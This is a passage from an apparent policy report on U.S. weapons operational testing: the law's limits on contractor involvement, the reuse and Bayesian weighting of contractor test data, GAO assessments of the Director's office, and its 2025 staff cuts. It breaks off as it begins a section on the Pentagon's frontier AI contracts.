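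A test director might also want the technician's help because five aircraft and their crews may be waiting, and nine idle hours could use up the remaining time on the range. The director could record the breakdown, estimate how long the soldiers would have needed to fix it, and pause the test while the technician makes the repair. Whether this is legal depends on what "involved in the conduct" of a test means, which section 4171 doesn't define. A repair outside the scored hours seems defensible if the failure stays in the record. But the technician might also tune the receiver while the cover is off, and then every later measurement would come from a better-maintained radar than soldiers could expect in the field.

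### The company owns the only simulator

The Army can afford to fly only five aircraft against the radar but also needs to know what happens when 40 attack at once. Only the manufacturer has a simulator that can reproduce such a raid. Banning the simulator altogether could leave the testers with no evidence about large raids, much as the B-52's test manager lacked the simulations he needed.

The law allows simulation as part of an initial operational test but not as a substitute for it. Under the 2024 Department of Defense instruction, the service's operational test agency must accredit a simulator for its intended use before the results can count, unless the Director waives this. The simulator must first be verified and validated, and the agency must know how uncertain its results are. For the radar, the testers could simulate the five-aircraft raids they had flown and compare the results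 with the real ones. A close match would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the simulator is right about a raid of 40 aircraft, which may overwhelm the crew in ways that five did not.

The company's engineers probably shouldn't run the simulator for the official results, because that appears to involve them in conducting the test. The Army would need to train its own operators and get access to the software. The instruction directs the program's test working group to identify the company data, tools and expertise it will need so that the contract can provide for them. If the program office forgets to ask for the simulator before signing the contract, the company can charge whatever it wants for it later.

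The ban on setting criteria is harder to apply. A simulator needs a rule for deciding when a missile has destroyed an aircraft, and the company's programmers may have written one years earlier for their own engineering work. If the Army uses that rule to score the test, the company has arguably helped set the criteria, which the law forbids it to do "in any way". The test agency would be safer writing its own rule and applying it to the simulator's raw output. It could still ask the programmers what each number means, because explaining a measurement is different from choosing it, though the two can be hard to separate in practice.

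### A consultant with a past

The Director needs an expert on jamming and finds a small firm that helped the manufacturer design the radar's receiver 15 years ago. The law disqualifies the firm because the ban has no time limit and covers work done for another contractor as well as for the military. The Director could issue a waiver, perhaps after limiting the firm to a narrow task and arranging for a government analyst to check its work.

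A waiver may sometimes be the better choice. Few people understand how a particular receiver behaves under jamming, and many of them probably learned this by working on it. An expert with no connection to the radar could miss a weakness that one of its designers would recognize immediately.

The ban also has gaps. It applies to advisers who worked on "such system", so a firm that has never touched the radar can advise on it even if the firm gets most of its income from the manufacturer's other products or hopes to win work on the radar next year. The Director might also hire a firm with no history on the radar, which then assigns the job to an analyst who spent five years designing it for the manufacturer. The law bars the Director from contracting with a "person" who took part, and in federal law "person" normally includes companies, but it's less clear that an employee's past disqualifies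 a new employer. And because the rule covers hired advisers, not officials, it wouldn't have prevented John Krings, the first Director, from overseeing tests of aircraft made by his old company.

Suppose a firm's only connection with the radar is that it helped the Army with an earlier test. It can help set the criteria for the operational test, because Congress added an exception in 1992 for work done for the government. But it can't advise the Director without a waiver, because the ban on advisers has no such exception. The difference makes some sense if Congress wanted the Director to get a second opinion from people who hadn't already worked on the service's tests.

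### Contractors who go to war with the weapon

A company's employees may maintain a weapon, or even operate it, in its operational test if they will always do that job once the weapon is in service. The test then shows how well the soldiers and the company perform together, which is the performance a commander would get in the field.

This lets a program manager bring the company's experts into the test. If the plan calls for permanent contractor support, the test could miss a bad repair manual or a radar too complicated for soldiers to fix. Section 4171 doesn't require the Army to keep to the plan after the test, so the Army could later send the technicians home to save money. The company also has a reason to send its best people to a three-day trial, while a battery in a long war would get whoever was available.

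The exception permits contractors to take part but doesn't require the testers to rely on them. To find out what happens if the technicians are killed, leave or never arrive, the testers could run some trials without them. The Director can insist on such trials before approving the plan for a major program. Otherwise the Army may discover only in combat that the radar doesn't work without the company. A similar dependence can arise with an AI model that runs on its developer's computers.

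The Department of Defense instruction describes the exception more broadly than the law. The instruction covers work that contractors will do when the system is "deployed in real DoD missions and operations", while the law refers to deployment in combat. Suppose company technicians will maintain a radar at peacetime air-defense sites but leave before any fighting. The instruction would seem to let them take part in the test, but for the initial operational test of a major weapon, the law takes precedence and would keep them out.

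### Where the limits stop

The ban on company employees is narrower than the Director's other powers because it applies only to the test that a major weapon program must complete before going beyond low-rate production. The law also requires the Director to approve test plans for less expensive programs that the office has designated as major, but subsection (d) doesn't necessarily keep contractors' employees out of those tests. It also doesn't cover follow-on tests of upgrades or early assessments of prototypes. The limits on advisers and criteria refer simply to "a system", so they seem to apply to smaller programs too.

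The instruction fills much of this gap by limiting contractors in operational testing generally, including the demonstrations that middle-tier programs hold. But it is department policy, so officials can change it without asking Congress.

Neither subsection restricts contractors in developmental tests. Contractors can also give the government their own test data, as long as somebody else sets the criteria for using it in the operational evaluation. The contractor builds the test articles and could be tempted to deliver unusually good ones, so the instruction requires hardware built with the parts, tools and processes intended for full production or fielding. The maintenance manuals must be drafts of the ones the troops will receive.

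The alternative test pathway that Congress created in December 2025 may matter more than any of these gaps. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, a reprint updated in September 2026, contains the text of the law and shows subsections (d) and (e) unchanged. The pathway covers programs that the Secretary designates and software programs that began after the law took effect, along with certain related hardware. The law exempts them from the initial operational test in section 4171. Subsection (d) bans company employees only from that test, so the ban no longer applies to these programs.

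Under the new pathway, the services must collect data from industry and have a process for validating it independently "if needed". The law gives the government ownership of all the raw test data and the Director unrestricted access to the data the services hold, which is better than relying on a company's summary. But the Director can't require a particular test plan or approve the tests in advance. If a service lets the developer's engineers run a trial, the Director can criticize the resulting evidence but can't use section 4171 to keep the engineers out of the trial.

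## When do independent evaluators accept the contractor's test data?

Federal law limits what a contractor's employees can do in a major weapon's operational test, but it doesn't stop the evaluators from using the contractor's data. Refusing that data would mean losing a lot of evidence. Developmental testing typically makes up more than 80 percent of a program's testing, according to *What Happened to DT&E?* (Hutchison, 2014), and contractors do much of it. Hutchison was arguing for the importance of developmental testing, so the figure may be high, but the loss would be large even if the share were half.

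Since the 1970s, the services have mostly let the tests overlap and tried to keep the evaluation independent. Operational evaluators can use results others collected, but they decide for themselves what those results show, and they finish with their own dedicated test.

### From separate tests to combined ones

The Pentagon's first directive stated that operational testing should be separate from developmental testing, and let the services combine them only where separation would cause unacceptable delay or cost. Kessler, a lieutenant colonel who had helped rewrite the Air Force's regulations, reported in *A Study of USAF Test and Evaluation Policy* (1977) that much of the service's testing fell under this exception and took place in combined programs. A separate operational test usually suited a small, cheap item but was often prohibitively expensive for something like an aircraft.

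The Air Force still wanted to look strict. In mid-1975, the retiring commander of its new test center warned the Chief of Staff that GAO didn't believe the services' test agencies were independent. He worried that GAO would recommend a new test agency under the Secretary of Defense. Partly to avoid GAO's criticism, Kessler's group copied the directive's sentence about separate testing into the new regulation word for word.

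Under the regulation issued in July 1976, combined programs merged the tests but kept the evaluations separate. The developing command and the test center shared their data so that neither had to repeat the other's work. The center managed the operational part of the program and sent its own evaluation to the Chief of Staff. If the center decided it couldn't judge the weapon properly from shared tests, it could hold separate ones. The group stopped calling the center's representative a "deputy director" because the center thought the title made its officer sound like the developer's subordinate. A senior general in the developing command complained that having two teams was "detrimental to truly combined and integrated testing".

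A 1977 draft of a new Pentagon directive loosened the rule on separate tests, allowing the services to combine them wherever this would clearly save significant time or money. But the operational test agency would still normally conduct independently the tests supporting a production decision.

By then some officials worried that the military was testing too much. The Defense Science Board's *Report of Task Force on Test & Evaluation Policies* (1977) examined six systems, including the F-16 and A-10 aircraft, and found little or no overtesting. This finding is fairly persuasive because most of the task force's members were executives at companies such as Boeing, Grumman and Raytheon, which might have welcomed fewer tests. The task force did find some duplication. Factories, developmental testers and operational testers could all collect reliability data but tended to work independently. The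 task force wanted them to coordinate their plans, with the operational results "most heavily weighted" because they came from the most realistic conditions, but it didn't propose a specific weight.

After Congress created the Director's post in 1983, two senior Pentagon officials proposed counting only field tests of production weapons as operational testing and calling all earlier tests developmental. That definition would have given the new office a clear role, but only after a weapon had entered production.

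By 1999, however, Philip Coyle, then the Director, and Jacques Gansler, the acquisition chief, were arguing that testers should check a weapon against its operational requirements early, when flaws cost much less to fix. Gansler also closed the developmental test office, and most of its resources went to the Director. Hutchison thinks interest in developmental testing then declined for a decade, until Congress restored the office in 2009. If so, the reform probably weakened the early tests it was meant to improve.

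The current Department of Defense instruction, from 2024, tells operational testers to "maximize the use" of relevant contractor and developmental tests.

### The conditions for reuse

The manufacturer of the hypothetical air-defense radar from earlier has run 100 trials on its own range and reports 95 successes. A trial succeeds if the radar gives a missile crew an accurate track in time to fire. The Army's test agency would like to use these results because it can afford only 20 trials of its own.

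The agency should plan before the company starts testing. Under the 2024 instruction, it has to identify in advance which contractor and developmental events could meet its objectives, as well as set its scoring criteria. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), treats the test plan as an agreement between the program manager and the testers. The plan has to link each major decision about the weapon to the measurements officials will need for it. Without such an agreement, the company could submit only its favorable results, and the agency could reject any result it disliked.

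The agency also needs the data themselves, because a summary can leave out important choices. The company may have attempted 112 trials and thrown out 12 that it blamed on faulty range equipment. If the radar was actually at fault in all 12, its success rate was 85 percent instead of 95. The agency can check this only with records of every attempt. The Department of the Air Force's *Mission-Oriented Test Readiness Certification* (2021), a manual for deciding when a system is ready for its operational test, calls for all contractor test data to go into a database that the program's test organizations share. It also advises program managers to ask for the documentation that outsiders would need to extract and analyze the data.

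The company may have changed the radar between trials. If it rewrote the tracking software after the 60th trial, the first 60 results come from a version of the radar that the Army won't buy. Those results may still be good evidence about the antenna or the power supply. The 2024 instruction therefore requires a way to review data the agency has already accepted, in case later changes to the hardware or software have affected them.

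Realism is usually harder to get. The Air Force manual advises testers to explain why data from a shared event are operationally relevant, which depends on both the test article and the environment. If no article representing the production version is available, testers may use an earlier configuration that the service intends to field, even if it plans to redesign the weapon later. The radar company's hardware might meet this condition, but the test environment could still be unrealistic if the company's own engineers tracked a single drone in clear weather.

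An observer from the test agency can notice things the data don't record, such as an engineer retuning the receiver between runs. The instruction directs the agencies to observe contractor tests and collect data from them, and the Air Force manual recommends controls to reduce the contractor's influence on shared data. This work requires staff, and GAO reported that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Director's office to reduce its workforce.

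The company's simulations still need the agency's accreditation, which covers only a particular range of conditions. Accrediting a model for clear weather doesn't show that it is reliable under jamming. Testers are supposed to use results from real trials to check and improve the model.

Even if the company's data meet all these conditions, the Army still has to hold a dedicated test. The instruction requires the initial operational test to cover everything that the shared events didn't. Program offices often want to shrink this final test, but the Air Force manual warns that this makes it harder to get the Director to accept the testing as adequate.

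### How much is a contractor's trial worth?

The Army's 20 trials use soldiers, several aircraft at once and some jamming. The radar succeeds in 14 of them, or 70 percent, compared with 95 percent in the company's tests. The evaluator has to combine the two results into one estimate.

The 2024 instruction encourages Bayesian statistics for work like this. A Bayesian analysis begins with a *prior*, which is what the evaluator believes before seeing any data, and updates it as results come in. A *uniform prior* treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. With this prior, the evaluator estimates the success rate by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first total by the second. For the Army's trials alone, the estimate is 15 divided by 22, or 0.68.

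To include the company's trials, the evaluator chooses a weight, *w*, for each of them. A weight of 1 treats a company trial as equal to an Army trial, and a weight of 0.1 treats ten company trials as equal to one. (Statisticians call this kind of discounting a power prior.) The estimate is then:

(1 + 14 + 95*w*) / (2 + 20 + 100*w*)

The last column of the table assumes that the Army requires a success rate of at least 80 percent.

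| Weight of each company trial | Calculation | Estimated success rate | Chance that the radar meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 / 22 | 0.68 | 11 percent |
| 0.1 | 24.5 / 32 | 0.77 | 35 percent |
| 1 | 110 / 122 | 0.90 | More than 99 percent |

Everyone involved could agree about what happened in all 120 trials and still disagree about whether the radar is good enough. The estimate reaches the required 80 percent when each company trial counts for about 0.17 of an Army trial. An evaluator who counts it as a fifth would therefore put the radar above the requirement, while one who counts it as a tenth would put it below. The formula doesn't determine the right weight. That depends on how closely the company's trials resembled combat, and judging the resemblance takes knowledge of drones, crews and jamming more than statistics.

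The results give some reason to doubt a weight of 1. The radar failed 11 times in all, six of them in the Army's 20 trials. If the Army's trials were no harder than the company's, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. The two sets of trials probably measured somewhat different things.

A low weight doesn't fully solve this problem either. At a weight of 0.1, the company's 100 trials become 10 trials with 9.5 successes. This reduces the amount of favorable evidence but doesn't correct for the easy conditions that may have produced it.

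It may be better to consider which conditions each trial gives evidence about. Suppose the radar succeeded in all ten of the Army's trials without jamming, but in only four of the ten with jamming. The company never used jamming, and its results agree well with the Army's unjammed trials. The evaluator could therefore give the company's data full weight for unjammed conditions and estimate a success rate of 95 percent. For jammed conditions, the company's data get no weight, and the estimate is 42 percent. If the Army expects jamming on half of its missions, the overall estimate is 68 percent.

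This is about the same as the estimate from the Army's data alone, even though the evaluator used all of the company's trials. Those trials make the Army more confident about the radar in easy conditions but not in hard ones, so the Army's next ten trials should probably all involve jamming.

Real trials rarely divide this neatly, because the crew, the weather, the terrain and the number of aircraft may all vary together. Evaluators could get evidence for a weight by having soldiers repeat some of the company's trials, or by checking how well company results predicted field results for earlier radars. They should settle the weight before they see the results. Otherwise, a program manager who knows that a weight of 0.17 is enough for a pass has a strong reason to argue for 0.2.

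The dispute would matter less with a larger operational test. If the Army ran 200 trials and the radar succeeded in 140, the estimate would be 0.70 without the company's data and 0.78 with all of it at full weight. With only 20 trials, including the company's data raises the estimate from 0.68 to 0.90. When a program uses contractor data to justify a smaller final test, its result therefore depends more on how much the evaluators trust the contractor.

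### The case for sharing

Integrated testing lets operational testers find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. An experienced sergeant watching a contractor's radar trial might point out that nobody wearing gloves could reach the power supply. If the sergeant first sees the radar in its final test, the Army may already own a dozen with the same fault.

Sharing also helps when test articles are scarce. The Navy can't build 20 aircraft carriers to try out a new design, and it may not want to use up a missile to confirm what an earlier firing has already shown.

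GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing argues that the Pentagon still involves its testers too late. GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with the methods of leading companies, which test a product repeatedly while designing it. These companies often use a *digital twin*, a computer model of a product that engineers update with data from the real one. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but its policies for major programs and the middle tier of acquisition, which account for most weapons spending, largely didn't.

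GAO also reviewed eight weapon programs. Officials in nearly half of them said they hadn't asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the document that shapes the contract. Leaving testers out can leave the government without a right to data it later needs. Air Force testers told the auditors that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. The acquisition strategy for the T-7A, a new training jet, didn't describe how testers would get timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model.

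Government testers have held back results too. Officials at the Air Force's main developmental test center said that testers there had historically not shared their findings until the final report was signed. So engineers who could have fixed a fault had to wait to hear about it.

GAO made 13 recommendations, most of them about bringing testers in earlier, testing in repeated cycles and asking users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy's test plans to include formal agreements on user feedback. The Navy said its policy already called for collaboration with users.

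The Pentagon also asked what the recommendations would cost and how much they would save. GAO agreed that costs mattered but offered no estimate. It relied heavily on the experience of commercial companies, which don't have to test their products against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. The benefits of earlier testing are plausible, and the cost of fixing a fault found late is well known, but GAO hasn't shown how much time its changes would save on a fighter or a warship.

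### How sharing can go wrong

The HARM missile is an example of officials relying too much on shared tests. In 1980 the Secretary of Defense certified it as ready for production largely on the basis of developmental firings. The data were real and the Navy's operational testers had watched the missiles fly, so the program could have met several of today's conditions for reuse, but the testers' presence didn't make the firings operational tests.

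Combined tests can lose realism even when everyone means well. Engineers usually want to change one thing at a time so that they can tell what caused a failure, while operational testers want to change many things at once, as happens in combat. A test that serves both may vary too much for the engineers or too little for the operational testers. According to Kessler, the users often failed to define what they needed from a combined test, and then found that it hadn't produced the right data.

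Testers may also become too close to the program. In 1975, the Air Force's Chief of Staff, General Jones, wanted people from the test center to work in contractors' plants and program offices to learn as much as possible about a new weapon. He also wanted the center to act as an adversary. Both ideas are sensible, but one person can't easily do both jobs. An officer who has spent two years planning shared tests with a company's engineers may be reluctant to announce that the tests were inadequate, especially if he or she approved the plan.

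The current Department of the Air Force manual creates a similar situation by having the chief developmental tester for a major program lead the test team jointly with a representative of the operational testers. This gives the operational testers influence early, when it is most useful, but it also makes them share responsibility for the team's decisions. Clear examples of testers who lost their independence this way are hard to find, because nobody can know what they would have written otherwise.

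The 1976 regulation gave the test center some protection by letting it hold separate events and report separately to the Chief of Staff. An agency also needs the means to replace data it rejects. The Air Force manual recommends keeping spare test articles and money in case shared data prove unusable. If the Army learns a month before the production decision that the radar company's trials don't count, and it has no radars, aircraft or range time left for new trials, it will be under heavy pressure to count them anyway.

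## Has independent test oversight worked?

About ten years after Congress created the Director's office, the Pentagon tried to weaken it. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) recounts that in 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel complained of unnecessary oversight, overly detailed reports, and too little freedom for the services to plan their tests and involve contractors. The next year the Pentagon proposed laws to reduce the office's authority. GAO testified that the proposals addressed perceived problems that nobody had documented, and Congress didn't pass them.

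In 1995 the House National Security Committee recommended repealing section 139, the law behind the office. Pryor and Roth responded with a resolution of support, which the Senate passed unanimously in August. But in December, the members of Congress negotiating the final defense bill were still considering repeal as part of a plan to shrink the Secretary of Defense's staff. Pryor, Roth and Grassley wrote to the committee chairmen that the office was already one of the smallest in the Pentagon. They also argued that abolishing it would leave the requirement for realistic tests in place and only make it unclear who should approve the plans and judge the results.

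The senators quoted Dick Cheney, Secretary of Defense during the 1991 Gulf War, who had said that independent test oversight "saved more lives" than perhaps any other single initiative. They gave no count of those lives, which would probably be very hard to make. The repeal failed, but the Pentagon kept trying to make testing quicker and cheaper, so Roth and Grassley asked GAO to find out what the office had accomplished.

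### How the office changed tests

GAO studied 13 expensive weapon programs. Its auditors interviewed 12 members of the Director's staff and 27 people from the services' test agencies, and checked their accounts against documents where possible. The Director's office had brought about more testing in eight of the programs and more realistic testing in nine. In five, its conclusions differed from the service's and were usually less favorable.

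The auditors chose only programs that the Director's office and the service's testers had identified as affected by the office, so the study can show how the office changed tests but not how often. The auditors also wrote that they couldn't tell whether the extra tests were necessary or worth their cost. *Independent weapons testing comes under fire again*, published by POGO, a watchdog group that defends the office, wrongly says the 1997 study concluded that operational testing saves time and money.

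Tougher tests sometimes strengthened the case for buying a weapon. The Director insisted that the Army test its new Longbow Apache helicopter alongside the older Apache. In those exercises, the older helicopters hit their own side 34 times and the new ones never did. The new model was also about eight times more likely to survive, by the testers' measure. Without this comparison, the Army would have had much weaker evidence that its upgrade was worth buying.

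### Faults found, and production approved anyway

The Javelin, a portable antitank missile, is probably the best example of a test that changed a weapon. The Army made more than 50 design changes after an operational test in 1993. It argued that technical tests had shown the new design was sound and planned no further operational test until more than a year after full production began. The Director insisted on an earlier test and had soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some of those missiles failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, a fault that might not have been found if the missiles had been fired straight from their crates. The Army then redesigned the harness.

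The Director's office shares the credit with the Army's own test agency, which had also wanted another operational test to check the launcher's reliability. Service testers told GAO that they found it easier to take positions unpopular with the program offices when the Director supported them. Such support could have helped the Navy's F/A-18 testers in the 1970s, who had warned about that aircraft for years.

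The M1A2, an upgraded Abrams tank, had more alarming faults. In its 1993 operational test, the turret sometimes moved without a command and the machine gun fired inadvertently. The Army's testers still judged the tank suitable, but the Director reported that it was unreliable and unsafe. The Pentagon approved full production anyway, though the Director's report led the Secretary of Defense to require more testing, which the Army considered unnecessary. When the turret moved by itself again in 1995, the Army stopped the test and changed the design. The problems didn't recur when testing resumed in July 1996.

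The Pentagon also approved full production of the C-17 transport aircraft despite unfavorable results. The Air Force had wanted to test mass parachute drops after that decision, but the Director insisted on testing them first. Turbulence behind each aircraft could collapse the parachutes of troops jumping from the next one, so the aircraft had to fly five and a half minutes apart. A drop that the Army wanted to finish in about 30 minutes would have taken two and a half hours. Approving the C-17 may have been reasonable, since it mostly delivers cargo to airfields, and commanders at least learned from the test what it couldn't safely do.

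It's harder to defend the decision on Joint STARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground. The aircraft had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria, and the other 53 needed more testing. When hills blocked the radar's view, the Air Force's testers recorded "nothing significant to report", and the Director objected that the crew hadn't been able to see anything.

### Did oversight raise costs and delay programs?

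Complaints about the office continued, and Congress asked GAO to look at them again. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked service officials which programs had had significant disputes with the Director from fiscal 2010 through 2014. The officials had good reason to mention their grievances, but they named only 42 of the 454 programs the office had overseen, about 9 percent. GAO then studied ten of the most serious disputes and found the Director's concerns valid in all ten. Three of the disputes had large effects on cost or schedule.

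| Program | What the Director wanted | Why the service or program objected | Estimated cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | Better test ranges to imitate current enemy defenses | The program didn't think it should pay for the ranges | About $491 million, from outside the program's budget |
| DDG-51 Flight III destroyer | An unmanned ship with the new combat system, to face live missile attacks | The Navy preferred a cheaper mix of manned ships, land sites and models | $320 million to $470 million, about $230 million of it possibly recoverable |
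| CVN 78 aircraft carrier | Underwater explosions near the ship before its first deployment | The Navy wanted to deploy the ship sooner | One to six months |

Three decades after GAO's warning about the *Ticonderoga*, the Director and the Navy were still arguing about how to test Aegis ships against supersonic missiles. The Director wanted an unmanned ship because firing such missiles at a crewed ship is unsafe.

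Some smaller disputes had mixed causes. The Marine Corps' Enhanced Combat Helmet program lost about a year and $2 million during testing, partly because the Director had introduced a new test standard. But a manufacturing change had also weakened the helmet, and it failed a small-arms test in 2012. The test revealed a problem that might otherwise have been discovered in combat.

The 2015 review probably underestimates the office's influence on costs, because it counts only disputes. The Army planned to have a new vehicle lay and recover its bridge 36 times in the operational test. The Director's statisticians wanted at least 65 repetitions, and the Army agreed to 66. The next program manager may plan for 65 from the start, which would cost just as much, but auditors would have no dispute to count.

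A 2011 study of 78 programs by the Director's office found that the extra cost of operational testing averaged about 1 percent of a program's total cost. This is small, but a program pays most of it in a few late years, when money is often short. An assessment commissioned the same year by the Pentagon's acquisition chief found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned costs or delays. That finding is fairly persuasive because the complaints had come from program managers under the same official. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* goes further, saying that operational testing doesn't cause significant cost increases in major programs, but this is hard to reconcile with the bills for the F-35 and the destroyer.

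The Director's office (DOT&E) also studied why programs run late. Its *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covers 115 programs that had slipped by six months or more, usually for several reasons. Trouble in running a test, such as a missing target or ship, contributed to 26 of the delays, while performance problems found in testing contributed to 87. The office concluded that testing mostly reveals the causes of delay rather than creating them. But it was judging its own work, and its list of causes had no obvious category for delays caused by unnecessary tests.

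Some of the delays also mattered less than they seem to. The longest, at least 15 years, came after an upgraded version of the Patriot air-defense missile failed to meet all its main requirements in a 2002 operational test. The Army still got missiles because it kept buying them, two years' worth at a time, but the program avoided for years the full-rate production decision that the test was supposed to inform.

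### Problems that came to light too late

Operational tests found problems that contributed to 49 of the 115 delays. In 17 of those 49, developmental tests had found none of the performance problems responsible. Critics can reasonably ask why a fault is not found until the last and most expensive test, when production has already begun.

Hutchison thinks the Pentagon and Congress caused this by concentrating on operational testing. In fiscal 2012, the Secretary's office budgeted $60.4 million to oversee operational tests and $15.8 million to oversee developmental ones, which make up most of a program's testing. He argues that programs began aiming to pass the final test when they should have been making sure a design was ready for production.

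The imbalance is real, but the Director's office is only partly responsible for it. Congress barred the Director from running developmental tests, and the acquisition chief closed the separate office for those tests in 1999, though the Director supported the closure. Programs also have their own reasons to hurry. The Pentagon's Inspector General found in 1996 that 4 of 15 weapons had entered operational testing before they were ready because the schedule called for it. Cutting the Director's office would not help, since it catches problems that early tests miss, but more money for early tests probably would.

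### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to reduce its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end all contractor support within seven days. In his memo, he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected to save more than $300 million a year, roughly four-fifths of the office's budget, which CBS News reported in June 2025 was about $377 million.

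The office had 126 authorized positions but only 106 were filled, so accounts of the cut start from different numbers. CBS News gives 118 civilian employees, perhaps from an earlier count. It also lists 15 military staff and one senior executive in addition to the 30 civilians who were to remain. GAO's unit-by-unit list for May 2025 adds up to only 89 positions, and the other 37 may have belonged to two units that the reorganization abolished. The cut comes to between 72 and 76 percent whether it is measured from 126, 118 or 106.

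The office recovered slightly, to 45 authorized positions by January 2026. Military Times (2026) says it had reached that number by the previous September.

When Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025, he gave a broader reason for taking such risks: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept more failures in buying weapons if troops got useful ones sooner. This is a serious argument, because troops waiting for a new weapon have to fight with the old one. But a weapon with an undiscovered fault is also an operational risk, and a faster system needs someone even more to notice quickly when a weapon doesn't work.

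The office has also managed with few people before. In 1997, when GAO found it influential, it had 41 authorized positions for 219 programs, or about five programs per position. It had about two per position before the 2025 cuts. In January 2026, with 45 positions and 173 programs, it had about four, still fewer than in 1997. The comparison is rough, because the 1997 figures leave out live-fire testing staff and the office has since taken on work such as assessing cyber defenses. The office also had to absorb the latest cuts in weeks, while losing its contractors.

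The most important of those contractors was the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had helped run the Panama rifle trial in 1968 and now managed the office's test data. After the institute's contract work stopped, the Director's staff could not access the office's central data store for about two months. The office also lost its senior deputies, whose rank had let them deal with the services' two-star generals on roughly equal terms.

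GAO reported in June 2026 that the remaining staff had more programs to watch, some in fields they didn't know well. The staff told auditors that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Military Times notes that the auditors identified this as a risk but did not confirm any cases. These staff had just lost most of their colleagues, so they had a stake in how the cuts were judged. But they identified a specific gap in electronic warfare expertise, which testers would need to find out whether jamming would blind the hypothetical radar.

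### Fewer programs and no public reports

The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs left the oversight list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight, and staff shortages may have influenced that judgment. POGO (2026) instead reports a fall from 251 to 152, possibly because it used lists from different dates.

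Coverage is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programs, but in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. The office's staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

Some Republicans were uneasy about the cuts too. Senate Armed Services Committee chair Roger Wicker said in 2025 that they "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy". That December, Congress responded with section 904 of the 2026 defense act, which contains the new rule on requesting enough money for the office, including for support from research organizations like the institute. Congress also told the office to report on how the reorganization had affected testing within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office hadn't done so by May 2026.

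On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes the removal to a fear that adversaries would use AI to exploit the data. The fear is plausible because software can now search thousands of pages for a pattern of weaknesses, but the reports were unclassified and people had been free to copy them for years. POGO found the files still available at their old addresses on August 17 and has posted its own copies.

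Section 139 doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the reports, but POGO argues that another statute does, because it covers reports the Pentagon must send to Congress. If POGO is right, withdrawing them was probably illegal.

Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, asked Hegseth in an August 12 letter to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also asked whether defense companies helped decide which programs left the list (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Terrill reported on August 31 that congressional leaders were demanding answers.

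Congress may do more in the 2027 defense act. Committees in both houses had finished their versions by June 15, but neither bill had become law by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House version, reprinted by Bill Sponsor, has a section titled "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation". GAO had asked lawmakers to consider whether those deputies should be senior executives again.

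### What would have happened without the tests?

There is fairly good evidence that the Director's office makes tests more realistic and reports more candid. It's harder to show that troops get better weapons as a result, because nobody can see how the same weapon would have turned out with a weaker test.

The Javelin missile comes closest to showing what would have happened without independent oversight, because the Army had already announced that it would start full production and wait more than a year for the next operational test. Unless someone else had noticed the faulty wiring in that time, the Army would have bought missiles that might not leave the launch tube.

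Combat can also show whether a test was informative. The upgraded Patriot was used in combat in Iraq in 2003, a year after its operational test. It did well against simple ballistic missiles, as expected from the test, but Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. A warning about friendly fire would have been more useful than the correct prediction about ballistic missiles, useful as that was.

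The office's largest effect could be that engineers fix faults because they know a realistic test is coming. Test reports never include these faults or the unnecessary trials that managers add to avoid arguing with the Director, so the office's benefits and costs may both be larger than they look.

A rough calculation shows how effective a test must be to pay for itself. Suppose the Army's 600 air-defense radars cost $6 billion and the operational test costs 1 percent of that, or $60 million. Fixing a jamming fault costs $20 million if the Army finds it in the first dozen radars and $600 million if it finds it after building them all. The test saves money if it raises the chance of finding such a fault early by more than about 10 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm of making troops wait for a good radar and the deaths a bad one might cause. Nobody knows how much testing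 raises the chance of finding a fault early in a typical weapon, and the 1997 cases can't be used to estimate it because the auditors picked programs that the office had influenced.

Comparing the programs that stayed on the Director's list after the 2025 cuts with those that left it could give a misleading picture of whether oversight works. Programs that left because they had finished testing probably had fewer problems already, and weaker oversight means that fewer faults get written down. Suppose half the programs in each group have a serious fault, and testers document 80 percent of the faults in programs the Director oversees but only 30 percent in the others. Testers would then have recorded serious faults in 40 percent of the overseen programs and 15 percent of the rest, making the rest look much healthier. A fairer comparison would track breakdowns, repairs and accidents in both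 groups after the weapons enter service, using the same rules for each.

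## Who tests the frontier AI models the Pentagon buys?

In the summer of 2025, weeks after Hegseth cut the Director's staff, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made agreements with four frontier AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, and the companies would help develop AI that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision (CDAO, 2025).

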